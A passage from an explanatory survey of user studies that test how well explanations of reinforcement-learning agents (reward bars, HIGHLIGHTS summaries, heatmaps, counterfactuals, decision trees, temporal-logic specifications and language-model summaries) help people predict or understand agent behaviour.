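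In a *next action* task, users predict what the agent will do next, such as which way the soldier will move. This is forward simulation applied to an agent. Researchers can find the right answer by running the policy, but users may guess it when there are only a few actions, and a multiple-choice question is hard to write when there are thousands. The explanation also can't mention the next action, because that would give the answer away. The most serious weakness is that an agent may take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach its goal, so one correct prediction covers very little of what it does.

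A *sub-goal* is what the soldier is trying to do over the next handful of moves, such as cross the nearest bridge, kill the skeleton in front of him, or go to the skeletons' cave. Developers often want to know this, but researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal and no objective way to find an agent's true one, so they have to label situations by hand.

In goal identification, users say what the agent is trying to do, for example whether the soldier is trying to protect the villager, kill skeletons, or die as soon as possible. Researchers know the right answer because they train several agents in the same world with different rewards. Designing and training all those agents takes work. The task is also easier than it would be outside a study, because users choose from a list of four goals and are told that one is right.

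*Change of state.* Users say what would have to be different for the soldier to act differently. In the example, moving the villager three tiles closer would be enough. Researchers can check any proposed change by running the policy again, but finding the smallest sufficient change takes a lot of computation. The test also favors explanations that consist of such changes, because their users have already seen the answer.

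### How three methods explain an agent

The agents in the main studies choose by comparing action values. The value of action *a* in state *s*, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes *a* now and follows its policy afterwards. Later rewards count for less:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …

*R*₁ is the next reward, *R*₂ is the reward after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the fourth step adds 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 to the value. The agent learns to estimate these values during training and takes the action with the highest estimate.

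Here are some invented values for Ms. Pac-Man at a junction, with a ghost approaching from the left:

| Action | Dots | Blue ghosts | Dying | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | 0 | −10 | −1 |
| Right | 4 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Up | 3 | 5 | −2 | 6 |

The agent goes up, because 6 is the highest total.

**Reward decomposition** shows the user the middle columns, usually as coloured bars. The developer first sorts the rewards into types that mean something to people, such as dots and ghosts. During training, the agent learns a separate value *Q*ᶜ(*s*, *a*) for each type *c*, and it chooses by their sum:

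*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*ᶜ(*s*, *a*)

In the table, going up scores one point lower than going right for dots and one point lower for the risk of dying, but five points higher for ghosts. The agent therefore goes up because it expects to eat ghosts, which a user couldn't tell from the totals of 6 and 3 alone. As with ProtoPNet's weighted scores, adding these values is the last step of the agent's calculation. But developers have to build the method in before training, and the bars don't explain why the agent expects five more points from ghosts by going up.

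**HIGHLIGHTS**, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, makes a short video of the agent at important moments. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst action values:

*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

At the junction this is 6 − (−1) = 7. In a quiet corridor where the three totals are 6, 5 and 5, it is only 1, since a wrong turn there costs almost nothing. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, set out the procedure, with these settings from the original experiments:

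1. Run the agent through 50 simulated games and compute the importance of each state it reaches.
2. Keep the five most important states found so far. When a more important one turns up, drop the least important.
3. Save a clip of 40 consecutive states around each, including ten that follow it, so that the viewer can see what led up to the moment and what came of it.
4. Leave a break of at least 50 states between clips so that they don't overlap.

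The most important moments in a game can look alike, so a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares a new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

Huber and colleagues had to change the formula for the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine joystick actions. Some of these, such as "left" and "up-left", do the same thing in many states, and the agents had largely ignored some of the duplicates. The worst action value could therefore be an arbitrary number the agent had never properly learned. They instead used the gap between the best and second-best values, which at the junction is 6 − 3 = 3. This works as long as the agent ignores the duplicates. If it had learned equal values for two best actions that do the same thing, the gap would be zero even at a life-or-death junction.

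Either way, importance depends on the agent's own estimates. If the agent has never learned that a certain corner is deadly, its action values there may all be similar, and the summary will probably leave the corner out, so a developer looking for faults could miss this one.

**Heatmaps** mark the parts of the screen that influence an action value. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, made theirs by altering one property of an object at a time, such as by removing a tank or changing its health by 30%, and measuring how much the value changed. Objects that changed the value more appeared brighter. Huber and colleagues instead started from the value and traced it back through the network, dividing it among the pixels. With either method, a ghost can be bright because the agent is chasing it or because the agent is running away from it,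 and the user has to work out which.

### Heatmaps and reward bars in a strategy game

Anderson and colleagues tested heatmaps and reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken a course in AI. About three quarters of the participants had played at least ten hours of strategy games.

The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Each time, participants saw the situation and predicted the target. They saw the agent's choice and their group's explanation (heatmaps, reward bars, both or neither) only after predicting, so the explanation couldn't reveal the answer. At the end of the two-hour session, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct ideas.

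People who had seen both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither (p = .005). Seeing only one explanation did not produce a significant improvement. When the researchers pooled the groups, the reward bars had a clearer effect (p = .012) than the heatmaps (p = .086).

The scoring may have favoured the reward bars a little. One of the four main ideas on the list was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the tutorial had described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the bars. Some of those 36 may have understood the agent better, and others may just have repeated the tutorial.

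That can't explain the most interesting answers in the study, in which eight participants with no training in AI described a real error in the agent's values. Those values included large penalties for harming friendly forces, even for actions that attacked an enemy. During training, the agent sometimes attacked at random, and its values still allowed for such accidents after the random attacks had stopped. The agent almost never attacked a friend, so people couldn't have seen the error by watching it play. All eight had seen reward bars, though most people who saw the bars missed the error.

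The explanations did not consistently help participants predict the agent's actions, and no group improved over the session. The results depended heavily on the situation. At four decision points, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to help. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group scored 25% or less, no better than guessing. At three, the control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst.

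One of those three shows what probably went wrong. A control participant reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, and was right. A participant with both explanations tried to combine the agent's own health, whether targets were friends or enemies, and a supposed preference for healthy targets, and was wrong. Having both explanations also added more time than the sum of what heatmaps and reward bars each added alone. So the group that described the agent best was sometimes the worst at predicting its actions. With only one of these tests, a study would have reported either a success or a failure.

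### Choosing which moments to show

Huber and colleagues asked whether the choice of scenes matters, and whether heatmaps add anything to a well-chosen scene. Their 133 participants watched clips of three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One agent learned from the ordinary game score, one got rewards only for eating power pills (also called energy pills), and one got an extra penalty whenever a ghost caught it. Half the participants saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the other half saw clips from random moments of play. About half of each group also saw a green heatmap over the video.

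In one task, participants chose the better player from each of three pairs of agents, with the game score hidden. Without heatmaps, people who saw the important moments got 2.1 of the three pairs right on average, while people who saw random moments got 1.63 (p = .014). Random guessing would average 1.5. In a second task, participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, and those who saw the important moments scored higher, both with heatmaps (p < .001) and without (p = .008).

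Everyone watched videos of the same agents for about the same time, so the gain must come from the selection of moments. This result also agrees with the original HIGHLIGHTS experiments, in which 40 and then 48 people compared agents that differed in skill and did better with selected clips than with random ones.

The heatmaps did not significantly improve performance in either task. The results were closest to significance when people compared agents using random clips (p = .062) and when people who had seen the selected clips described a strategy in their own words (p = .088). People shown heatmaps mentioned them in fewer than a third of their written justifications.

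In pilot studies, several people also misread the heatmaps. They took a heatmap that spread over many areas as a good sign because the agent seemed to be considering more information, but that agent was looking everywhere because it hadn't yet learned what mattered. The heatmaps were also hard to use for finding an agent's goal. They mostly lit up the area around Ms. Pac-Man herself, so looking for bright power pills would not have helped a user recognise the power-pill agent. The researchers' own checks also showed that the maps hardly changed with the action they were supposed to explain.

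### Reading an agent's priorities from reward bars

After this result, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) replaced the heatmaps with reward bars in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They ran one study of motorway-driving agents with 127 people and another of Ms. Pac-Man agents with 159. Participants saw either important or randomly chosen moments, with or without bars. Those with bars saw still images instead of the videos shown to the others, because moving bars would have been hard to read.

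The driving agents had different rewards for the same three things. The "Fast and Furious" agent got 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent gave more weight to, or that it weighted both equally.

Reward bars improved the answers in both studies. With randomly chosen moments, the gain was significant for driving (p = .014) and stronger for Ms. Pac-Man (p < .001). HIGHLIGHTS without bars helped only in Ms. Pac-Man (p = .002), perhaps because driving agents don't have many different ways to behave. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars gave no significant gain in either study.

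Septon and colleagues suggest that the combination may still help when an agent's preferences are close. For the Fast and Furious agent, people shown bars and important moments were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for people shown bars and random moments. But the confidence intervals overlap widely (41–69% and 34–54%), and the researchers chose this agent after seeing the results, so the difference justifies little more than another experiment.

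The bars' success is less impressive than it looks, because they nearly display the answer. If the question is whether an agent gives more weight to dots or ghosts, and the chart has a tall bar for dots and a short one for ghosts, people only need to read the chart. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have suited the task too well. The Ms. Pac-Man study was also somewhat circular, since the researchers determined the correct answers partly by inspecting the agents' action values, which are the numbers the bars show.

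They had good reason to do this, because a user who knew the whole reward table could still be wrong about the agent's priorities. An agent trained on the ordinary rewards concentrated on normal pills because the maze has so many of them, although each earned it less than a power pill or a ghost. The reward bars would show the user what the agent actually prioritized. People evidently can read priorities from these bars, but Anderson and colleagues' results give little reason to think they can then predict what the agent will do in a new maze.

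### Identifying the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked directly about the goal. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with its own reward:

- *eat dots*: +1 for each dot
- *eat energy pills and ghosts*: +1 for each energy pill and each blue ghost
- *survive*: +0.5 for every time step alive
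- *lose a life*: −0.5 for every time step alive

No sensible player would have the last goal. Towers and colleagues included it because a developer looking for faults also needs to recognise irrational behaviour.

They compared four explanation methods. One shows a video of the agent acting in a similar situation from its training. Another charts the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 time steps, with a sentence or two of text. The other two explain only the next action. One names it in words, and the other is a heatmap of what influenced it.

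The researchers recruited 100 participants through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each participant saw all four methods in random order and answered four questions about each, which gave 400 answers per method. In every question, they saw a moment from the game with an explanation, chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence. The study had no group without explanations, but its design largely makes up for that because the researchers paired each of 20 game situations with all four agents. The situation therefore gave no hint of the goal, and someone who ignored the explanations would have scored 25% on average.

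The table shows how often participants were right. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, cover answers that participants marked "confident" or "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct | Share of answers given with confidence | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
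| Heatmap | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

Only the video helped with every goal. With it, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four answers right, compared with nine, eight and five for the other methods. About five would do so by guessing.

Even with the video, accuracy ranged from 69.3% for the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts to 40.5% for the agent that ate dots. Participants mistook the dot-eater for the ghost-hunter slightly more often than they recognised it (46 answers to 41). This is understandable, since a short clip of either agent shows Ms. Pac-Man running through corridors and eating the dots that lie on the way to everything else.

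The 34.9% for expected rewards is mostly due to one goal. Participants recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus signs without knowing how it played. Even 50.5% is arguably low, since anyone who knew how the four rewards worked could have got this goal right every time.

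The other three goals all produce positive numbers. To tell them apart, a user would have to realise that a dot-eater can expect frequent rewards, a ghost-hunter occasional ones and a survivor a steady half point. A display of rewards probably did so much worse here than in Septon and colleagues' study because Towers and colleagues did not show what the expected rewards were for, whereas Septon and colleagues' bars had labels such as "eating normal pill".

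When the explanation named the next action, participants again recognised one goal more often than the others. They identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time and were close to chance on the rest. But they chose "survive" for 144 of the 400 questions, or 36%, across all agents. Answering "survive" that often would have made them right about the surviving agent 36% of the time even if they had learned nothing, so the explanation added at most about ten percentage points. Towers and colleagues suspect that people more readily believe an agent wants to survive than that it wants to die.

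The heatmap was worse than uninformative. Participants' overall score was within the range expected from guessing, but their errors weren't random. For each of the four agents, the most popular answer was wrong. Participants looking at the agent whose goal was to lose a life most often said it was eating dots. Towers and colleagues think the network uses different parts of the screen for a goal than people would consider important, so the natural reading of the heatmap leads people to the wrong goal.

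Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, except with the video. With heatmaps, they were confident in nearly half of their answers but got fewer than a quarter of those right. When the explanation named the next action, only 21% of the 48 answers marked "very confident" were right. With the video, accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones, excluding the five answers marked "very unconfident".

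Perceived understanding was no better a guide to accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their understanding of the video at 3.56 and of the next action in words at 3.50, though their accuracy with the two differed by 24 points. A sentence such as "the agent will move left" is easy to understand but doesn't tell people what the agent is trying to achieve, and participants seem not to have noticed the difference.

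These results have several limitations. The median participant finished the whole study in 14 minutes, despite having to learn four unfamiliar kinds of explanation, and several said they were confused by the task or the explanations. The agents also made mistakes. When an agent trained to survive runs into a ghost, it looks just like one trained to lose a life, so a user can get its goal wrong while interpreting the evidence reasonably. Towers had also helped to develop the two methods that scored highest, so an independent replication would be useful.

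The study also doesn't show why the video worked. Choosing a situation similar to the one in question may have helped, or any clip of the agent playing might have worked as well. Including a group that watched random clips, as Huber and colleagues did, would have settled this.

### Showing when the agent would act differently

A counterfactual explanation of an agent shows a changed situation in which it would choose another action. Earlier methods made small changes to the screen until the action changed. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, object that two situations can look almost the same yet be many moves apart, or that chance events may keep the agent from reaching one from the other. Their method searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to the changed one. It favors sequences that are short, that the agent would be likely to follow, and that still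 lead to the desired action despite chance events.

Of the 153 people recruited for the study, 121 passed the attention checks and were included in the analysis. The game was a 5 × 5 grid where the agent had to shoot a dragon, with trees and walls in the way. Participants studied ten situations for each of two agents. Each situation came with the agent's action and two counterfactual explanations, one for chopping an obstacle and one for shooting. Participants then predicted the agent's action in ten new situations without explanations. People who had studied RACCER's examples were right 76.19% of the time, compared with 70.94% for people who had studied examples from an earlier method, GANterfactual-RL (p = .0185).

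No group went without counterfactual explanations, so both methods might have helped, or neither.

The two agents also had different preferences. One took longer routes to save costs, and the other chopped through walls to finish quickly. When asked which agent to use when cost mattered and which when speed mattered, people who had seen RACCER's explanations chose correctly 53% of the time, and people in the other group 59%. Guessing would give 50%. These participants could predict about three quarters of the agents' actions, but they did little better than guessing at which goal each agent favored.

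In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) address a different problem, that an agent may behave well where it was trained and badly elsewhere. Their method pauses the agent at a random point, has a second policy steer it somewhere unfamiliar, and then returns control to the agent. The user watches a video of what happens next.

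They tested this in a grid of four rooms, with an agent that had learned to reach its goal from one room but usually failed from another. Some participants saw clips from places unfamiliar to the agent. Others saw clips from the training room, either chosen at random or showing the moments when the agent was most certain of its action, an idea similar to HIGHLIGHTS. Participants then had to pick the agent's real behaviour in the unfamiliar room from three videos. Each group had ten people.

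| Clips shown | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random moments in the training room | 4% |
| Most certain moments in the training room | 15% |
| Unfamiliar places | 36% |

Guessing would give 33%, so the new method's 36% is no evidence that people understood the agent. The other two figures are far below chance. Those participants had only seen the agent succeed, so they probably chose the wrong answer whose video showed an agent that always succeeds. The clips were genuine, but they misled people about whether the agent ever fails.

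Any summary of an agent's best or most important moments, including HIGHLIGHTS, has this problem if all the moments come from the places where the agent was trained. Huber and colleagues' participants avoided it because the questions were about the same game they had watched.

In a second task, three groups of 17 to 21 people predicted whether an agent would succeed from a given starting point. They were right 63%, 64% and 69% of the time, with no significant difference between groups. Each agent in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the rooms came up equally often, always answering "fail" would have been right about 75% of the time, which is more accurate than any of the groups.

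### Agents built on language models

Many agents now in use are language models that work on a task for hours by writing text, running programs and editing files. The tests above don't carry over easily to these agents. The next action may be a page of code, so there is no short list of options to choose from. The user usually sets the goal in a written instruction, so asking her to identify it would be pointless unless the agent has started pursuing a different one.

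She does have a long record of everything the agent did. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better display of such records helps people navigate them. Their interface, AgentGUI, separates the agent's reasoning from its actions, shows how long each step took and lets the user preview the files it produced. Eight volunteers answered questions about two records, one in AgentGUI and one in the agent's standard viewer. The questions covered the agent's overall activity, its use of time, its output files, the commands it ran and the errors it met.

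With AgentGUI, participants answered 93% of the questions correctly, compared with 80% with the standard viewer (p = .031), and took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 (p = .023). One participant's score of 50% with the standard viewer accounts for part of the difference in accuracy. The design was careful for such a small study. The researchers varied which interface people used first, used different records for the two interfaces and gave everyone five minutes to explore each one.

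All the answers were in the record, though, and the quiz told participants where to look, so the study measured how quickly and reliably people can look up what an agent has done. That ability is useful to someone who supervises several agents at once and needs to find errors in their logs. But a user who can say which files an agent changed may not be able to predict whether it will ask her before deleting one. To test that, researchers would have to show people only part of a record, ask what the agent did next, and compare their answers with the rest of the record.

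## Explaining a policy as a decision tree, program, text or logical formula

People who learn about an agent from video clips know only how it behaved in those clips. A written policy covers every situation, including ones in which nobody has seen the agent act. Take an invented policy for a car on a three-lane motorway. As a decision tree, it looks like this:

```
Is there a car close ahead?
├─ yes: Is the left lane free?
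│       ├─ yes: move left
│       └─ no:  slow down
└─ no:  Is the right lane free?
        ├─ yes: move right
        └─ no:  keep going
```

A programmer would write the same policy as nested if-else statements:

```
if car_close_ahead:
    if left_lane_free: move_left()
    else: slow_down()
else:
    if right_lane_free: move_right()
    else: keep_going()
```

Written as a sentence, the policy is "If a car is close ahead, move left if the left lane is free and slow down if it isn't; otherwise, move right if the right lane is free and keep going if it isn't."

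All three versions have the same content, but people may understand one better than another. Suppose a car is close ahead, the left lane is blocked and the right lane is free. A reader might expect the car to pass on the right, but under this policy it slows down. With the tree, she finds this out by answering two questions and can ignore the other half of the diagram. With the sentence, she has to work out which condition each "if it isn't" belongs to. The words "move right if the right lane is free" may also mislead her, because they apply only when there is no car ahead.

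### Predicting a car's next moves from four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested how much the format of an explanation matters. They chose a policy that was originally written as a tree, because a tree that imitates a neural network may only approximate the agent's behaviour. The policy came from a collection of 200 that people had specified for a simulated motorway car, and it was about one level deeper than the example above.

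The 231 Mechanical Turk participants each saw the policy in one of four formats: a tree, a program, a text generated from the tree with a template, or a modified text with simpler wording and indentation. Beforehand, each watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed, although the same policy controlled the car in both cases.

Participants then watched four eight-second clips and chose the car's next moves from five options, such as "move right and speed up". They answered the same four questions again with the explanation in front of them. Repeating the questions could have improved their answers by itself, but every group repeated them, so the comparison between formats is still fair.

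People with the tree answered more of the four prediction questions correctly than people with either text. The regression estimated the difference at 1.1 questions for the template text (p < .01) and 1.3 for the modified text (p < .001), which is a large effect.

Tambwekar and Gombolay also calculated a score that accounts for confidence. A correct answer earns between 0.2 and 1 point, depending on the participant's confidence, and a wrong answer loses the same amount. The score is the total with the explanation minus the total without it. Someone who goes from a slightly confident wrong answer (−0.4) to a very confident right one (+0.8) gains 1.2 points. The tree scored 2.5 points higher than the modified text, and the program scored 1.4 points higher than the modified text.

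Participants rated the modified text as more useful than the tree (p < .05) and the program (p < .001), even though people who had it predicted worse. This conflict between ratings and performance is narrower than the paper's summary suggests. Participants rated the tree and both texts as easier to use than the program, with no reported difference between the tree and the texts, and the format made no significant difference to trust. The survey questions referred to "this explainable agent", so some participants may have rated the car more than the explanation.

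The modified text did better on the confidence score, relative to the tree and the program, among people with little computer science experience. More experienced people were less inclined to rate text above programs. Only 46 participants reported any computer science experience, and Tambwekar and Gombolay don't state whether the tree still beat the modified text among those with none. The tree's advantage for ordinary passengers may therefore be smaller than the overall figures suggest.

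Some people found their explanation unhelpful. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task, and another said it made them doubt their first answer. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also quotes someone who struggled with the tree and wanted an animation showing its rules at work on the video. Watching the car crash worsened people's attitude to the agent but didn't affect how well they predicted its moves.

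### Judging whether a formula guarantees success

Someone who has to approve a self-driving car needs to know both what it will do next and whether it could ever crash. To rule out a crash using a decision tree, she would have to follow the car from one situation to the next, for every way the traffic might develop.

Engineers often write such requirements in a temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what happens over time. Signal temporal logic (STL) deals with measured quantities such as position and speed. Two of its operators are enough for the experiments described here:

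- **G**[*a*,*b*] *φ*: the condition *φ* holds at every moment from *a* to *b*.
- **F**[*a*,*b*] *φ*: the condition *φ* holds at one or more moments from *a* to *b*.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, quote this formula from the research literature as a simple case:

*φ* = (*φ*₁ ∧ *φ*₂) ∨ (¬*φ*₁ ∧ *φ*₃)

*φ*₁ = **G**[470,491] (*z* < 1.69)
*φ*₂ = **G**[473,490] (*v* ≥ 3.31)
*φ*₃ = **F**[473,491] (*y* < 10.54)

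The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", and *z*, *v* and *y* are measured quantities. The formula means that if *z* stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then *v* must stay at or above 3.31 from 473 to 490. If *z* reaches 1.69 at any point from 470 to 491, then *y* must drop below 10.54 at least once between 473 and 491. So the formula is an if-else statement, although few people would notice that from the symbols.

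A formula like this is a specification. It doesn't pick an action for each situation, as the driving policy does, but rules out some courses of action and allows all the others. This makes it hard to check. Suppose an agent wins a game by reaching a goal within 30 steps without ever standing next to an opponent, and its specification is

**F**[0,30] (at the goal) ∧ **G**[0,20] (not next to an opponent)

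The second condition ends at step 20, so the agent could meet the conditions and still lose by brushing past an opponent at step 21 before reaching the goal at step 28. But a reader will probably picture the agent going around the opponents to the goal and conclude that it always wins.

Researchers commonly describe such specifications as interpretable to humans because each part has a meaning that someone can put into words. Others call prototype models interpretable by design for much the same reason. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable to humans, but none had tested this on people.

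They then tested 62 participants, mostly members of the public, with some experts in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. Each participant judged 30 specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. A specification was valid if every plan it allowed would win. Participants could answer "valid", "invalid because no plan can satisfy it" or "invalid because it allows a plan that loses". They saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees.

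Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give about 33%. Half the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would score 50% on average. But that person would never find a fault, so the participants' lower score doesn't mean they learned nothing.

Participants' errors show a clear bias towards answering "valid". On valid specifications, they were right significantly more often than wrong. On specifications that allowed a losing plan, they were wrong significantly more often than right (p < .0001). Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Wrongly answering "valid" is the worst kind of error in a safety check, because the reviewer approves a system that can fail.

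The English version contained no unfamiliar symbols and still didn't lead to significantly better answers, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation. Participants tended to prefer the English version, though. Neither the specification's length nor its nesting depth had a significant effect.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and some who knew the field well still scored poorly. The 13 participants who knew it best were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods don't necessarily have practice in checking specifications by hand.

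### How trained people misread temporal logic

People can misread even very short formulas. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), a related language that counts in steps instead of measured time. They began the work after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed the mistake, although some of the audience knew LTL.

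The study tested students in a university logic course over several years and 29 researchers who had used linear temporal logic (LTL) before. When translating LTL into English, students got 23% and 24% of translations wrong in two rounds, and researchers got 15% wrong. Both groups made more errors translating English into LTL, where students got 47% wrong in both rounds and researchers got 28% wrong. A user only needs to read formulas to understand an agent, but has to write them to give a robot new rules.

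Two of the mistakes are easy to make in everyday language too. The formula "Red **U** Green" means that the red light stays on until the green light comes on, and that green will come on at some point. About half of the students in one round missed the second part, as did nine of the 11 in a later one. Others thought that red had to go off when green came on, which the formula doesn't require.

The other mistake is to read in an "always" that isn't there. In LTL, a formula without **G** ("always") in front applies only from the starting moment. **X** means "in the next step", so "Red ⇒ **X**(**X**(**X**(Red)))" means that if red is on at the start, it will be on three steps later. Several students and researchers thought the formula applied whenever red is on. When writing formulas, people often left out a **G** that the rule needed.

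Translating a formula into English can make its meaning ambiguous. Greenman and colleagues asked people to formalise a sentence saying that a blue light "will turn on". The researchers meant that it would be on now or later, but some students reasonably thought the light had to be off before it came on. A user who reads a policy in plain English may likewise be sure of a meaning that the developer didn't intend.

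### Whether practice helps

Siu and other researchers next tried to teach people to check specifications by working through examples. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked 55 adults to judge ten specifications each, this time as either valid or invalid. One group only judged them. Two other groups had to draw routes on the grid before answering. They had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the specification to answer "valid", or one losing route that obeyed it to answer "invalid". In one of these groups, software checked each route and rejected any that broke the rules.

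| Group | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

These figures exclude eight people who had evidently given up. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences in accuracy between them were not significant. Drawing took people almost twice as long and brought no clear benefit, though the study was too small to rule out a modest one. The scores aren't evidence of progress since the earlier experiment, because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among three and the specifications were different.

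The routes people drew suggest why the exercise didn't help more. When the specification was invalid, people who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules than people who answered correctly. They understood the rules well enough to find winning routes, but three winning routes don't prove that every route wins. Some people who correctly answered "invalid" did so because they had drawn a losing route that the specification didn't allow.

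One participant had a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot wanted to be caught and check whether the rules allowed it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, and trying the task on lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for them at work. They also note that their participants had only one session, while much of the evidence for learning by doing comes from courses lasting a semester or longer.

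### Summaries written by a language model

A neural network's policy has no short tree or formula to print out, so *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to describe such agents in ordinary prose. A program turned what an agent saw and did in 50 episodes into text, such as "move forward" or "turn left", and the language model summarised the patterns it found in this log.

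They applied the method to seven agents in small grid worlds. In one world, the agent had to find a key and unlock a door. One agent could see only a few squares around it. According to the summary of this agent, it moved ahead until it met an obstacle and then turned, keeping to the right-hand wall.

Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched the agents and wrote their own summaries. The language model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points on average, with partial matches counting half. The students also checked the language model's points and judged 82% correct, scored the same way. Admoni and colleagues conclude that invented content was rare, but a user cannot tell which points are doubtful. For example, one summary included the claim that an agent often checked nearby squares for walls, and none of the students who reviewed that claim agreed with it.

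In the user study, 192 people compared these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos, which show an agent at important moments. After watching a longer video of the agent, 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding its overall behaviour. Participants then received either text or video summaries of three agents and had to pick out each agent from three short clips. Both groups did better than guessing, with no significant difference in accuracy for any agent. However, people given text were significantly more confident about the short-sighted agent.

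This is a fairly good result for the text, since people with the video only had to match one video to another, while people with the text had to recognise a behaviour from its description. But one of the three agents headed efficiently for its goal, one could barely see and one moved at random, so someone could tell them apart without being able to predict what any of them would do next.

Several participants also believed that the text explained why the agent acted as it did. One said it had revealed the "strategies and code" the agent was using. The language model had only a log of the agent's behaviour, so it could describe a habit of turning right but had no information about what inside the agent produced it. A summary like this describes a pattern in the agent's behaviour, whereas a tree that is itself the policy shows the rule the agent follows.

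### What makes a written policy usable

The right length for a written policy depends on what the reader wants from it. A decision tree with three yes-or-no questions on every path has at most seven questions in total, while one with ten on every path can have 1,023. A reader who wants to know what the car will do in one situation still answers only ten questions, but the full tree can have 1,024 outcomes, too many for anyone to check for mistakes. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of length, but their longest specification had only 49 symbols, and they noticed a slight tendency towards more errors on the more complex specifications.

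A developer can shorten the text by giving a contrastive explanation, which describes only how the policy differs from one the reader already knows, for example, "It drives like last year's version, except that it no longer moves back to the right after overtaking." The reader then has to remember last year's version correctly and combine it with the change.

The best format also depends on the task. A tree takes the reader from one situation to one action, which is what Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants needed. It helps much less with a guarantee about every possible plan, and in Siu and colleagues' experiment it did no better than a formula. People's preferences aren't a safe basis for choosing a format either, because participants in both experiments tended to favour text that didn't improve their performance.

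Changing the question people are asked may therefore help more than rewriting the policy. In Greenman and colleagues' study, people also judged whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, though Greenman and colleagues' participants had more training and only two answers to choose from. Hurley and colleagues suggest having software find plans that only just obey a specification and show them to the user. In the invented game above, the user would see the agent brush past an opponent at step 21 and reach the goal at step 28, and would then only have to decide whether she wanted that.

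## Whether automatic measures can replace tests on people

Many of the user studies so far needed more than a hundred participants, so a developer who wants to compare twenty versions of a heatmap method can't easily run a study for each one. A computer can score all twenty overnight, and another team can repeat the calculation and get the same scores. Functional evaluation can also catch an unfaithful explanation before it misleads anyone. For example, if the bank's list puts debt first when the system relied on the applicant's postcode, she may pay off the debt for nothing.

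Some methods do so badly on automatic checks that testing them on people would be a waste of time. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heatmaps for a trained model with heatmaps for the same model after replacing its learned numbers with random ones. Some methods produced much the same picture both times, so their pictures can't tell anyone what the model learned.

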